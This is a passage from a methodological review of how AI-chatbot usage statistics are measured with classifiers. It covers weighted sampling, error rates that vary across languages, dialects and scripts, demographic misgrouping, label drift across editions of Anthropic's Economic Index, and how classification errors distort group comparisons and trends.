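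Among about 400 users with both survey answers and labels, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more positive labels. This suggests the classifiers can distinguish more emotional users from less emotional ones, but it doesn't show how common emotional use is.

In a separate randomized trial, Phang and colleagues classified individual messages and counted a conversation as positive if any message was. As when researchers label a conversation in chunks, this rule favors false positives in long conversations. To check how much this mattered, Phang and colleagues calculated how often a random selection of *K* messages would include at least one positive. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *a* are positive, the adjusted score is:

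score = 1 − C(*N* − *a*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. A conversation with one positive label among 100 messages gets a score of 0.1 if *K* is 10. The adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to the others but left the overall pattern similar. It reduces the weight of true and false labels alike, so a single real request for help in such a conversation also scores only 0.1.

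### Sampling that favors likely positives

A screen saves money by discarding most conversations, but researchers then don't learn what it missed. They can instead sample likely positives more heavily and still include some of the other conversations.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.3% of 1,000,000 conversations, and a screen marks 10,000 of the 1,000,000 as likely to involve it. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain only about six true cases. Researchers could instead draw 1,000 from the marked group and 1,000 from the other 990,000. Each sampled conversation then represents 10 conversations if it was marked and 990 if it was not. If people find 300 cases in the marked sample and none in the other, the estimate is 300 × 10 = 3,000 cases, or 0.3%.

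The unmarked group contributes most of the uncertainty. Finding one case among its 1,000 sampled conversations would add 990 cases to the estimated total and raise the estimated share to 0.4%. Even if the sample contains no cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 3,000 missed cases, which would double the estimated share.

Dobi and colleagues do this with a continuous risk score instead of two groups. They make an item more likely to enter the sample if it has more views or a higher score, then weight it by the inverse of its selection probability. A small constant ensures that even items with very low scores can be chosen. In production, including the risk score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as large, depending on the policy.

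Favoring high scores too strongly can widen the interval. In a simulation, using the score unchanged made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

This kind of sampling reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. If a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% labeled the 1,000 conversations from the unmarked group, it would wrongly flag one of them on average. That one error would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 0.4%. A person should therefore check every positive from the unmarked group before the figure is published.

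## Errors that differ across languages, dialects and user groups

A few false positives can create a difference between two groups that doesn't exist. Suppose that 5% of conversations in each group concern health and that a classifier finds 85% of them in both. It wrongly labels 1% of the other conversations in group A but 4% in group B, perhaps because people in group B write in a style that confuses it. The measured shares are then:

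Group A: 0.85 × 5% + 0.01 × 95% = 5.2%

Group B: 0.85 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 8.1%

Health seems to be about 55% more common in group B, and labeling more conversations wouldn't correct this.

If two groups have the same prevalence *p*, the gap between their measured shares depends on the gap in sensitivity (Δ*s*) and the gap in false-positive rates (Δ*f*):

Δ*m* = *p* × Δ*s* + (1 − *p*) × Δ*f*

If a category covers 5% of conversations in two user groups, a 3-point gap between the groups' false-positive rates adds 2.85 points to the difference in their measured prevalence, while a 30-point gap in sensitivity adds only 1.5. If the category covers half of all conversations, gaps of the same size in false-positive rate and sensitivity have the same effect.

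Unequal errors can also reverse a real difference. If 8% of group A's conversations concerned health, its measured share would be 7.7%, still below group B's measured share of 8.1%.

Correcting both groups with the same error rates widens the false gap between them. A validation sample with equal numbers from both groups would give a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. Using that rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 3.3% for group A and 6.7% for group B, so the false gap grows from 2.9 points to about 3.5. This happens because the correction subtracts the same amount from both shares and then divides by a number below 1.

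### Clio's accuracy in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues reported Clio's accuracy by language on conversations written by Claude. It ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, with between 1,243 and 1,357 conversations per language. They conclude that Clio performs consistently across languages, and the results support this. The gap between the best and worst of the 15 languages was 2.7 points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.3 points if the true accuracy were 94% in every language.

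Even a gap this small could matter for rare topics. If it is real, and wrong labels spread evenly over the other 19 categories, a topic that makes up 0.5% of conversations in both languages would have a measured share of 0.72% in English and 0.85% in Georgian.

The test also provides little evidence about accuracy on single topics, since it had only about 65 conversations per topic in each language. Tamkin and colleagues report that elder care comes up more often than is typical in Japanese and Chinese conversations. An overall accuracy of 94% in those languages doesn't show that Clio recognizes elder care equally well in Japanese and English.

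A bigger limitation is that Claude wrote the test text. Unless told otherwise, Claude probably writes tidy Hindi in its native script, whereas many people type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. The test shows that Clio works about equally well on Claude's writing in 15 languages, but it is weaker evidence of how well Clio handles what people type in those languages.

### Agreement in four countries

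Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested their classifiers on real conversations, but with far fewer of them. For each country, they compared the classifiers' labels with those of one human reader:

| Country | Kappa for Asking, Doing or Expressing | Kappa for work, coursework or personal | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.72 | 0.79 | 50 |
| Pakistan | 0.53 | 0.84 | 48 |
| India | 0.51 | 0.90 | 47 |
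| Nigeria | 0.44 | 0.76 | 49 |

The intent classifier's kappa is 0.28 higher in Brazil than in Nigeria, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.63, so the classifier may not work better in Brazil. If chance agreement was about the same in both countries, these kappas correspond to roughly 6 disagreements in Brazil and 12 in Nigeria. The difference in kappa is also the largest of six pairwise differences between countries, and the largest of several differences tends to be large even when all of them are due to chance.

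The samples show that the intent labels are better than chance in every country, since even Nigeria's interval starts at about 0.16, but they can't show that the classifier works equally well everywhere or rank the countries by how well it works. This matters because the study compares how often people in each country use ChatGPT to express themselves, and the classifier overuses that label.

Nigeria had the lowest kappa for both classifiers, even though language-detection software classified 96% of its Doing conversations and 85% of its Expressing conversations as English. The table doesn't fit a simple pattern in which the classifiers do best in English, but the samples are too small to rule out that Nigeria came last by chance.

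The comparison is harder still because the researcher who labeled all the conversations read English and Hindi directly but Urdu and Portuguese in English translation, while the classifier read the originals. A translation usually preserves a request for a recipe, but it can lose the irony or affection that separates Expressing from Asking. Some disagreements in Pakistan and Brazil could therefore come from the translation. Translation could also have raised agreement if the translator and the classifier interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way.

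The study also had no second reader, so it could not measure how often readers disagree in each country. Nigeria's kappa could be lower because the classifier made more mistakes there, the conversations were harder to label, or the reader was less familiar with how Nigerians write.

### Dialect

Evidence that classifiers treat dialects differently is older than today's language models, and much of it concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many but not all African Americans use. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among test tweets that the workers hadn't labeled offensive, the classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users.

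Yet the classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This is possible because the workers had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive (at least 88%, as the two AAE figures together imply). Reporting only accuracy by group would have made the classifier appear to work better for AAE.

Some of the error came from the workers' labels. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some workers which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those workers said that a tweet in African American English (AAE) could offend someone in 33.1% of their answers, compared with 42.5% for workers who weren't told. If a classifier learns to call harmless AAE tweets offensive because the workers did, validating it against those workers' labels will count its mistakes as correct.

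Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found the same bias in all of them. The choice of annotators also matters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of this research, describes a later study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

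Those classifiers learned from tweets that people had labeled, whereas a modern usage classifier follows a written prompt, so the old error rates may not apply. But *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found dialect effects in current models too. All 19 models in the study, from nine organizations, rated texts in AAE as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English and rated the AAE writers as less educated. Eighteen also rated the AAE texts as more toxic, but the average gap was about an eighth of the gap for professional tone.

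For usage statistics, the gap in professional tone may be the more serious problem. If a work classifier treats a professional tone as a sign of paid work, it could miss more work messages in AAE and make speakers of that dialect seem to use chatbots less for their jobs than they do. This is a guess, because rating a text's tone is a different task from deciding whether it concerns work.

### Romanized and mixed text

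Many people type languages such as Hindi in Latin letters, which is called *romanized* text. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care that users had sent to an Indian health organization. Of the Hindi messages, 83% were romanized. People labeled 3,153 messages as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell, and language models then labeled the same messages. These are the averages for the four best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

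| | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labeled as emergencies | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Non-emergencies labeled as emergencies | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergencies labeled as too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Sensitivity barely changes with the script, but the false-positive rate nearly doubles, much as in the invented example of groups A and B. If 5% of messages in each script were emergencies and the rest clearly weren't, the measured share would be 7.0% in native script and 10.3% in romanized text. A health organization might wrongly conclude that people who type in Latin letters have more emergencies.

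People who use different scripts may also write about different things, or write less clearly. To isolate the effect of script, Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 453 English health questions into six languages, in both native and romanized script. The models' *weighted F1*, an average of F1 over the labels, was 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions than on the native-script ones. So the script itself causes errors, at least on text that a model has romanized.

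Converting the real messages back to native script before labeling them recovered most of the loss. GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Both models scored about 78 on messages originally written in native script. A pipeline that measures chatbot usage could add the same step.

Other results on script vary by task. In *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), six language models missed an average of 47% of unsafe Bangla prompts in native script and 63% of the same prompts after machine romanization. A safety team that used such a classifier could wrongly conclude that people who romanize their messages make fewer unsafe requests. But *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) found no clear advantage for either script when models answered questions that mixed English with Bengali,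 Hindi, Marathi or Urdu. Spelling may matter less for understanding a question than for choosing between labels that are hard to tell apart. The English words in the mixed questions may also help models understand them.

### Low-resource languages

*Low-resource* languages are those in which models have less text to learn from. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which models graded text, and describes very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It also covers a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, which measured whether models give the same content the same grade in different languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.3. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), agreement was even lower for low-resource languages, including for models trained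 to be multilingual.

The models Fu and Liu tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may be more consistent. Grading an answer is also more subjective than deciding whether a message asks for a recipe. Still, such inconsistency would affect comparisons between languages, because the same conversation would receive different labels depending on its language.

The amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict how accurately a classifier will label it. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), models marked the names of people, places and organizations. They agreed well with the human annotator on a Greek dataset but poorly on a Czech one, though neither language is especially rare online. According to the paper, agreement also depends on the human annotators. If each language has different annotators, a careless one can make the classifier look worse in one language than in another.

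### Mistakes in the grouping

Comparing groups also requires labeling each user's group, and those labels can be wrong. Chatbot companies often don't know a user's gender, for example, so OpenAI has inferred it from first names. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that this misclassifies people with gender-ambiguous names, a particular concern in India. They asked participants directly instead. Their results for India mostly resembled the patterns OpenAI had found using names, which is somewhat reassuring, but they didn't measure how often inferring gender from names produced the wrong label.

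Randomly assigning some people to the wrong group makes the groups look more alike, especially when one group is much smaller. In the Indian sample, 77% of participants were men. Coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. Suppose a tool had guessed gender from names and misclassified 10% of women and 10% of men, and everyone had contributed the same number of conversations. Because there were so many more men, 27% of the people in the "women" group would have been men. The gap in coursework would have shrunk from 8 points to about 5.6, even if every coursework label had been correct.

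Mistakes that aren't random can make the gap between men and women look larger or smaller than it is. Many Sikh first names, such as Harpreet, are common among both men and women. If a tool labeled everyone with these names as male, the "men" group would include many Sikh women, and any difference between Sikh users and others would affect the comparison between men and women.

A model could infer demographics from the conversation instead of the name, but how much the text reveals depends on the language. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao and colleagues had annotators relabel short texts under more detailed rules. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed with a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Italian adjective endings often reveal the speaker's gender, and English has few such cues. The best of four models, all from 2025 or earlier, had an F1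 of only 0.44 for recognizing that a speaker was a child or teenager, although the researchers had deliberately included many hard cases.

Language detection causes similar problems. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that common language detectors were more likely to mistake AAE for another language. A study that keeps only conversations detected as English would lose some AAE conversations, probably those that differ most from standard English, so its measured error rates for AAE speakers could be too low.

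Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a detection tool that often fails on romanized Hindi and Urdu, and on mixed text. They therefore recorded only whether each conversation was in the country's dominant language, and excluded conversations with fewer than 20 characters of user text. In Nigeria's greetings and small talk cluster, the tool labeled 51% of Expressing conversations as English, compared with 90% of Asking and Doing conversations. People may switch languages when they chat, but detection error could still explain part of the gap, because detectors are least reliable on short texts and a greeting without a request is likely to be short.

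Pasted text creates a different ambiguity because it may not be in the user's language. If someone writes one line in Urdu above three paragraphs of English that they want translated, a detector will probably label the conversation English, since most of the text is in English.

The same words can also affect both how a text is grouped and how it is labeled. Sap and colleagues identified AAE with a model that relies on typical words, and some of those words also made their classifier more likely to choose "offensive". On a large set of tweets grouped by inferred dialect, the classifier rated AAE tweets offensive about twice as often as white-aligned ones. When they instead grouped tweets by users' self-reported race from a survey, the ratio was 1.5. The two ratios measure different things, since African Americans don't write every tweet in AAE, but only the survey grouping is independent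 of the words in the tweet.

### How to validate by group

A validation that combines all groups can miss a serious failure in one of them. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), people checked a model's labels in seven languages and confirmed 104 of 117, or 89%. If the checks were spread evenly, each language had about 17. The overall figure would be the same even if all 13 rejected labels were in one language, where the model would have been right only about a quarter of the time.

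Researchers should draw a separate random sample from each group they plan to compare, and report the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each. The annotators should be able to read the original text and know the dialect. At least two people should label each item, so that researchers can tell whether errors arise because a group's conversations are hard to label or because the classifier is poor. Where possible, some annotators should also label items from several groups, because differences between annotators could otherwise look like differences between groups.

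The number of labels depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many labels in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

| Gap to detect | Labels needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 90% and 68% | 50 |
| Accuracy of 90% and 85% | 680 |
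| Sensitivity of 85% and 75% | 250 true members |
| False-positive rates of 1% and 4% | 420 non-members |

With fifty conversations per country, as in the four-country study, researchers can therefore reliably detect only very large gaps. When a category is rare, sensitivity is the rate that requires the most labeling to compare. At a prevalence of 5%, researchers would have to label about 5,000 random conversations in each group to find 250 that truly belong to the category.

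Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that groups have equal error rates. To establish that two false-positive rates of about 2% differ by no more than one percentage point, researchers would need roughly 1,500 conversations outside the category from each group, even if the two samples gave identical rates. Comparing 15 languages would therefore require more than 20,000 labels.

Reading only the conversations that the classifier flagged takes much less work. In the example of groups A and B, precision is 82% in group A and 53% in group B, and reading about 40 flagged conversations from each group would usually reveal that difference. Because precision also depends on prevalence, researchers should multiply it by the measured share, which gives 4.25% in both groups and removes the false gap. This check can't reveal a difference in sensitivity, because it excludes the conversations that the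 classifier missed.

Researchers can also rewrite messages in another script or dialect and count how many labels change. Since the content stays the same, they can tell that the classifier labels the two versions differently without knowing the correct labels. Native speakers should do the rewriting, or at least check it, because romanized Hindi written by a model may be more regular than what people type. This test can reveal a bias, but researchers still need error rates measured on each group's own messages to correct the published shares.

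## When the classifier, the prompt or the pipeline changes

Error rates can differ between periods as well as between groups of users. When a published share rises from one report to the next, people may be using the chatbot differently. The company may also have switched to a new classifier model, prompt or pipeline that labels the same conversations differently, which is called *label drift*. Or the same classifier may be making different mistakes because people now write in ways it handles less well.

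### Splitting a change into its parts

A *bridge sample* is a set of conversations labeled by both the old and the new classifier. It can separate label drift from the other two causes, but not those two from each other.

Take an invented company that reports the share of messages about paid work in spring and in autumn. The true share rises from 40% to 45%. The old classifier wrongly labels 10% of other messages as work in both seasons. It finds 90% of the work messages in spring but only 80% in autumn, because people have started to write shorter requests. The new classifier finds 90% in both seasons but wrongly labels 20% of other messages. These are the measured shares:

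| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (true share 40%) | 42% | 48% |
| Autumn (true share 45%) | 41.5% | 51.5% |

If the company switches classifiers between the two reports, it publishes 42% and then 51.5%, a rise of 9.5 points. Running both classifiers on the autumn messages splits that rise in two:

published change = (new on autumn − old on autumn) + (old on autumn − old on spring)

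9.5 = 10 + (−0.5)

The first part is label drift. The second is the change that the old classifier alone would have reported, and it suggests that work use fell slightly when it actually rose by 5 points. Let *p*, *s* and *f* again be the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate, with 1 for spring and 2 for autumn. Then:

change under one classifier = (*s*₁ − *f*₁)(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + *p*₂(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)(*f*₂ − *f*₁)

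The real change contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The loss of sensitivity contributes 0.45 × (−10) = −4.5 points, and the false-positive rate contributes nothing because it stayed the same. The company would need human labels from both seasons to measure these terms separately.

The size of the drift also depends on which messages are in the bridge sample. It is 10 points on the autumn messages and 6 on the spring ones. A large gap between the two suggests that at least one classifier's error rates changed, although a change in the mix of messages can also produce one.

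### Six editions of the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index shows how quickly such changes accumulate:

| Edition | Conversations from | Classifier model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – |
| March 2025 | 11 days in February and March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Filter for occupational relevance dropped |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Countries and business API traffic added |
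| January 2026 | One week in November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nine new classifiers |
| March 2026 | One week in February 2026 | Not named in the main text | Far more coding-agent traffic in the API sample |
| June 2026 | Continuous sampling, spring 2026 | Not named in the main text | Output classifier, new product breakdowns |

One of the main measures is how people work with Claude. In *automation*, the user either hands over a task with little back-and-forth (a *directive* conversation) or only passes on feedback while Claude does the task. In *augmentation*, the user works with Claude to learn or to refine something, or asks Claude to check their work.

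For the March 2025 edition, Anthropic (2025) replaced the classifier model and stopped filtering out conversations unrelated to any occupation. The share of learning conversations rose from about 23% to 28%, while augmentation as a whole stayed at 57%. Anthropic says that dropping the filter gave similar results and that the new model was more accurate on its internal benchmarks. But a more accurate classifier can give a different share even if the conversations haven't changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also just become the default chatbot, so the rise could come from the change in the model that answered users or the change in the model that labeled their conversations.

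The September 2025 edition includes a bridge sample. Appel and colleagues labeled the same August conversations twice, finding 49% automation with Sonnet 4 and 45% with the previous classifier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The March edition reported 57% augmentation, so automation was at most 43% then. If it was exactly 43%, label drift accounts for 4 of the 6 points by which automation rose. If about 3% of the March conversations fitted neither group, automation was about 40%, and drift accounts for 4 of 9 points.

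The edition's most striking result also depended on the classifier. Appel and colleagues reported that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time, by 49% to 47%. The old classifier would almost certainly have shown augmentation still ahead. It would have put automation ahead only if at least 10% of conversations had fitted neither group, and with Sonnet 4 only about 4% did.

Appel and colleagues report that directive use rose significantly under the old classifier too, so the change of classifier doesn't explain the whole trend. They add that it rose across many occupations, which is evidence against a shift in the mix of tasks but not against label drift, because a classifier that applied "directive" more readily would probably do so in most occupations. Their longer comparison, from 27% directive use in the first edition to 39% in August, also spans the earlier switch from Claude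 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, which the bridge sample doesn't cover.

The trend reversed three months later. In the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues reported that automation had fallen from 49% to 45% and directive use from 39% to 32%. They suggest that new features such as file creation and memory made people's use more collaborative. But they had also switched their classifier to Sonnet 4.5. They report no rerun to test the switch, and write only that the effects of using different models "tend to be modest". The previous switch had moved automation by 4 points, as much as it fell this time.

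The API figures provide a weak check, since the classifier changed there as well. Automation went from 77% of API records in August to about three-quarters in November, so Sonnet 4.5 doesn't seem much less likely than the previous classifier to label records as automation in general. However, API records are single exchanges, and the switch could have affected longer chats more.

Changing the denominator can affect results as much as changing the model. The January edition puts computer and mathematical tasks at 46% of API traffic in one chapter and 52% in another, and office tasks at 13% and 15%. Both pairs differ by roughly the same ratio, so the higher figures probably leave out records that match no occupational task. The 6-point gap for computer and mathematical tasks is three times the rise from 44% to 46% that the edition reports between August and November. A reader who compared the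 August figure of 44% with the November figure of 52% would see a rise of 8 points instead of 2.

### Scores for complexity, autonomy and success

The nine classifiers added in January 2026 measure, among other things, how long a task would take a person without AI, how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude (autonomy), and whether Claude succeeded. When Appel and colleagues checked different versions against human ratings, a simple prompt for task success did better than a more elaborate one. They kept a step that lets the model reason before answering only for autonomy and the two estimates of task time, with and without AI, because reasoning substantially improved only those three measures.

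Label drift in a score is like a teacher becoming more or less strict in grading. Average autonomy was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If a new model changed the scores of a tenth of all conversations from 3 to 4, the average would rise by 0.1 without any change in what users delegated.

Significance tests don't detect a change in how the model grades conversations. The March 2026 edition compared the new measures across two periods for the first time. Anthropic found that the schooling needed to understand users' prompts had fallen from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and that the estimated time a person would need alone had fallen by about 2 minutes, from roughly three hours. Nearly all the changes were significant at the 0.1% level, but with a million conversations in each sample, even very small differences are significant. If the schooling estimates have a standard deviation of four years, a difference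 of 0.02 years would be enough. The test shows that differences this large are unlikely to come from sampling, but a tiny change in the model's grading would also produce a significant result.

Comparisons within one edition are safer, because the same classifier labels both groups. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in its coding tool, Claude Code, than in other Claude conversations. Label drift can't explain that gap, though the classifier could still make different errors on the two groups.

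### When the records change shape

The March 2026 edition also shows how a product can change what the classifier receives. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and the pipeline labels each call as a separate task. If 460 of 1,000 API records were about coding, ten more coding jobs of 20 calls each would raise coding's share of records from 46% to 55%.

The split may also affect other labels. Anthropic describes coding as moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API, but also reports that automation in the API data fell sharply between November and February. Both can be true, because a developer may hand over an entire job while a single call from the middle of it looks like someone refining code step by step. If the classifier labels such calls as augmentation, more delegation would show up as less automation. Anthropic doesn't test this explanation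 in its main text, and a change in what businesses do with the API could also have caused the fall.

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its short sampling windows with daily sampling. It describes all the earlier samples as seven days long, although the one for March 2025 covered eleven. A single week can be unrepresentative. Between the November and February samples, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter breaks in some countries. Daily sampling will let researchers compare one February with the next.

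The June figures are harder to compare with the older ones, however. Personal use made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November and 42% in February. The June edition puts it at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, or about 39% over a week if traffic is the same every day. That looks like a drop of 3 points since February. But the June figure also includes Cowork, a product in which Claude can work on a task by itself for hours, and it covers a different season. Publishing the figure for chat alone next to the combined one would show how much of the difference comes from adding Cowork.

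The new output classifier, which sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 categories, has no earlier results for comparison. The June edition reports that 17% of conversations produced an explanation, but nobody can say whether that is more or less than a year before unless Anthropic runs the new classifier on old conversations.

### One classifier for the whole period

OpenAI's 2025 study has no label drift, because Chatterji and colleagues used the same classifiers for every month from May 2024 onward. This is easy in a one-time study, where all the labeling can be done at the end. They labeled everything with models released after the sample ended.

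The classifiers' error rates could still have changed from month to month. For example, the classifier sees only the ten preceding messages. If conversations grew longer over the year, more users would have mentioned their job too early for it to see, and its sensitivity for work messages would have fallen. Validating on WildChat can't detect this, because those conversations don't follow the monthly changes in ChatGPT's traffic.

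The measured share of work messages fell from 47% to 27%. If the true share had stayed at 47% and the false-positive rate at 5%, sensitivity would have had to fall from about 94% to 52% to produce the whole decline. A drop that large is unlikely in a classifier that agreed well with people, so the direction of the trend is probably right. A fall in sensitivity from 94% to 89% is much more plausible, and would account for more than 2 of the 20 percentage points. An error of that size matters more for smaller trends, such as those in a loosely defined label like Expressing.

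### How much labels move

The Economic Index found a 4-point difference between two model versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4. Rewording a prompt can have a larger effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found shifts of 8 to 28 points after rearranging clauses, and shifts of this size can change the outcome of a hypothesis test.

Repeating a run with the same model and prompt changes a published share far less. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 10% of non-members on any one run, and its runs correlate as strongly as those of Zhang and Martinez's largest model (about 0.72). Two runs will then disagree about 5% of the non-members, but the disagreements go in both directions and nearly cancel. Over a million conversations, the share would typically vary by about 0.02 percentage points from run to run. A company could therefore repeat its analysis, get the same percentage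 to one decimal place, and still see it move by several points after the next model upgrade.

### Ways to keep a series comparable

The simplest remedy is to *pin* the classifier, which means using exactly the same model version and prompt for every report. This prevents label drift for as long as the model remains available. Outside researchers depend on the provider to keep running it, unless they use a model whose files they can download. Pinning also rules out switching to more accurate models. An old model may label new kinds of conversation poorly, such as agent sessions that last for hours, and the series would then become less accurate over time even without label drift.

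Relabeling the old conversations with the new classifier makes the series consistent and applies the better model to all of it. The computing cost is modest for a large company. At the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues listed, having the stronger Claude model read a million conversations would cost about $5,400. A bigger drawback is that relabeling changes figures that other people have already used, so the company has to publish revisions and explain them.

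A bridge sample is cheaper, because it can be small. Both classifiers label the same conversations, so only the ones whose label changed add uncertainty. If *d* is the share of labels that changed, δ the net change in the measured share and *n* the number of conversations, the 95% margin of error for the drift is:

1.96 × √((*d* − δ²)/*n*)

If 10% of labels change and the net drift is 4 points, the margin of error is about 1.9 points with 1,000 conversations and 0.6 points with 10,000. Analysts can then subtract the drift from the new figures to continue the old series, but the uncertainty grows with each switch. After five switches with 10,000 conversations each, the margin would be about 1.4 points, not counting errors from applying one month's drift to other months.

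A bridge should report how many labels changed in each direction, as well as the net difference. A drift of 4 points could mean that 4% of labels changed, all in one direction, or that 12% moved into the category and 8% moved out. In the second case the two classifiers define the category differently, and their shares could diverge much more in another country or product. The September 2025 edition gives only the two totals for automation, 45% and 49%. It doesn't give the share of directive use under the old classifier, although the comparison was meant to check the trend in directive use.

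Researchers can also keep a fixed set of test conversations with human labels and run every new classifier on it. Anthropic's internal benchmarks may work this way, but the March 2025 edition gives no scores from them. A fixed set can show whether a new model's errors differ from the old one's, even when no one is allowed to read the current logs. It can't detect mistakes on new kinds of conversation, because its conversations never change. If the set is public, later models may have been trained on it and do better on it than on private logs. Researchers would have to keep adding recent conversations, label them by hand, and report results on the older conversations separately.

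Recording versions takes almost no effort. Each published figure should come with the exact model version, the full prompt, the list of categories, the sampling rules and the denominator. This record doesn't correct errors by itself, but nobody can reconstruct the old classifier without it. Appel and colleagues released the full prompts for the January 2026 measures in an online appendix, so others can see whether a definition changed and run the prompts on public conversations to estimate the effect.

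### When the old conversations are gone

Companies can't relabel old conversations without the text, which privacy rules may require them to delete. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and publishes a report every three months, it will have only the labels and totals from the previous sample by the time it adopts a new classifier.

The company can still build a bridge in the other direction by running the old classifier on the new conversations, as Appel and colleagues did in September 2025, but only while the old model is available. Once the provider has retired the model and the company has deleted the old conversations, the company can no longer measure the drift on its own traffic. The safest time to build a bridge is therefore before the switch, when both classifiers and a current sample are available.

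Partial deletion is harder to notice. If 35% of the conversations in an old sample were personal, and users have since deleted 40% of the personal conversations and 10% of the rest, only 26% of the remaining conversations are personal. A perfect new classifier would report 26% for the old period, and the 9-point drop from the original figure would look like label drift. Comparing the old and new labels of the surviving conversations avoids this mistake, but it can't show how the new classifier would have labeled the deleted ones.

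If a company kept the summaries and deleted the transcripts, analysts could run new classifiers on the old summaries, but only to measure things the summaries happen to contain. A two-sentence summary from 2025 may show that someone wanted help with a spreadsheet, but it probably won't show how much of the decision-making they left to Claude, because nobody was measuring that yet.

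## How errors distort associations and trends

Using one classifier throughout prevents label drift, but its mistakes can still distort comparisons between groups or periods. Constant error rates make real differences look smaller, while error rates that vary with the group, period or writing style can exaggerate a difference, reverse it or create a false one.

### Constant errors shrink a difference

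Suppose that health makes up 10% of conversations on desktops and 30% on phones, and that a classifier has the same sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* on both. For a true share *p*, its measured share is *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*. Subtracting one device's measured share from the other's removes the first *f*, which leaves:

measured difference = (*s* − *f*) × true difference

Since specificity is 1 − *f*, the factor *s* − *f* equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. The earlier health classifier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has a factor of 0.75. It would measure 12.5% on desktops and 27.5% on phones, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 20. The same factor applies to a slope, such as the monthly change in a topic's share.

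Ratios can shrink much more. If health made up 1% of conversations on desktops and 2% on phones, the measured shares would be 5.75% and 6.5%. A topic that is twice as common on phones would seem only 13% more common.

Constant errors can't create a difference between two equal shares, and they can't reverse a real one if *s* is greater than *f*. But they make real differences harder to detect. With a factor of 0.75, researchers need roughly 1.8 times as many conversations (1/0.75²) to find a gap as reliably as with perfect labels.

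### When the labels define the groups

Sometimes researchers use the classifier's labels to define groups, then compare an outcome they can count, such as conversation length. Suppose conversations that are truly about health average 12 messages and all others average 6, but the group labeled "health" contains some of each.

In the validation table for the health classifier, precision was 64%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of items labeled as non-members that truly are non-members, was 855 of 875, or 97.7%. The group averages are then:

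labeled health: 0.64 × 12 + 0.36 × 6 = 9.8 messages

labeled not health: 0.023 × 12 + 0.977 × 6 = 6.1 messages

The difference is 3.7 messages instead of 6. In general:

measured difference = (precision + negative predictive value − 1) × true difference

Here the factor is 0.62, but it depends on how common the category is. If only 1% of conversations concerned health, the same classifier would have a precision of 14%, so the factor would be about 0.14 and the six-message difference would shrink to 0.8 messages. A study could therefore find almost no link between acute distress and long conversations because distress is rare and most conversations labeled as distress are false positives.

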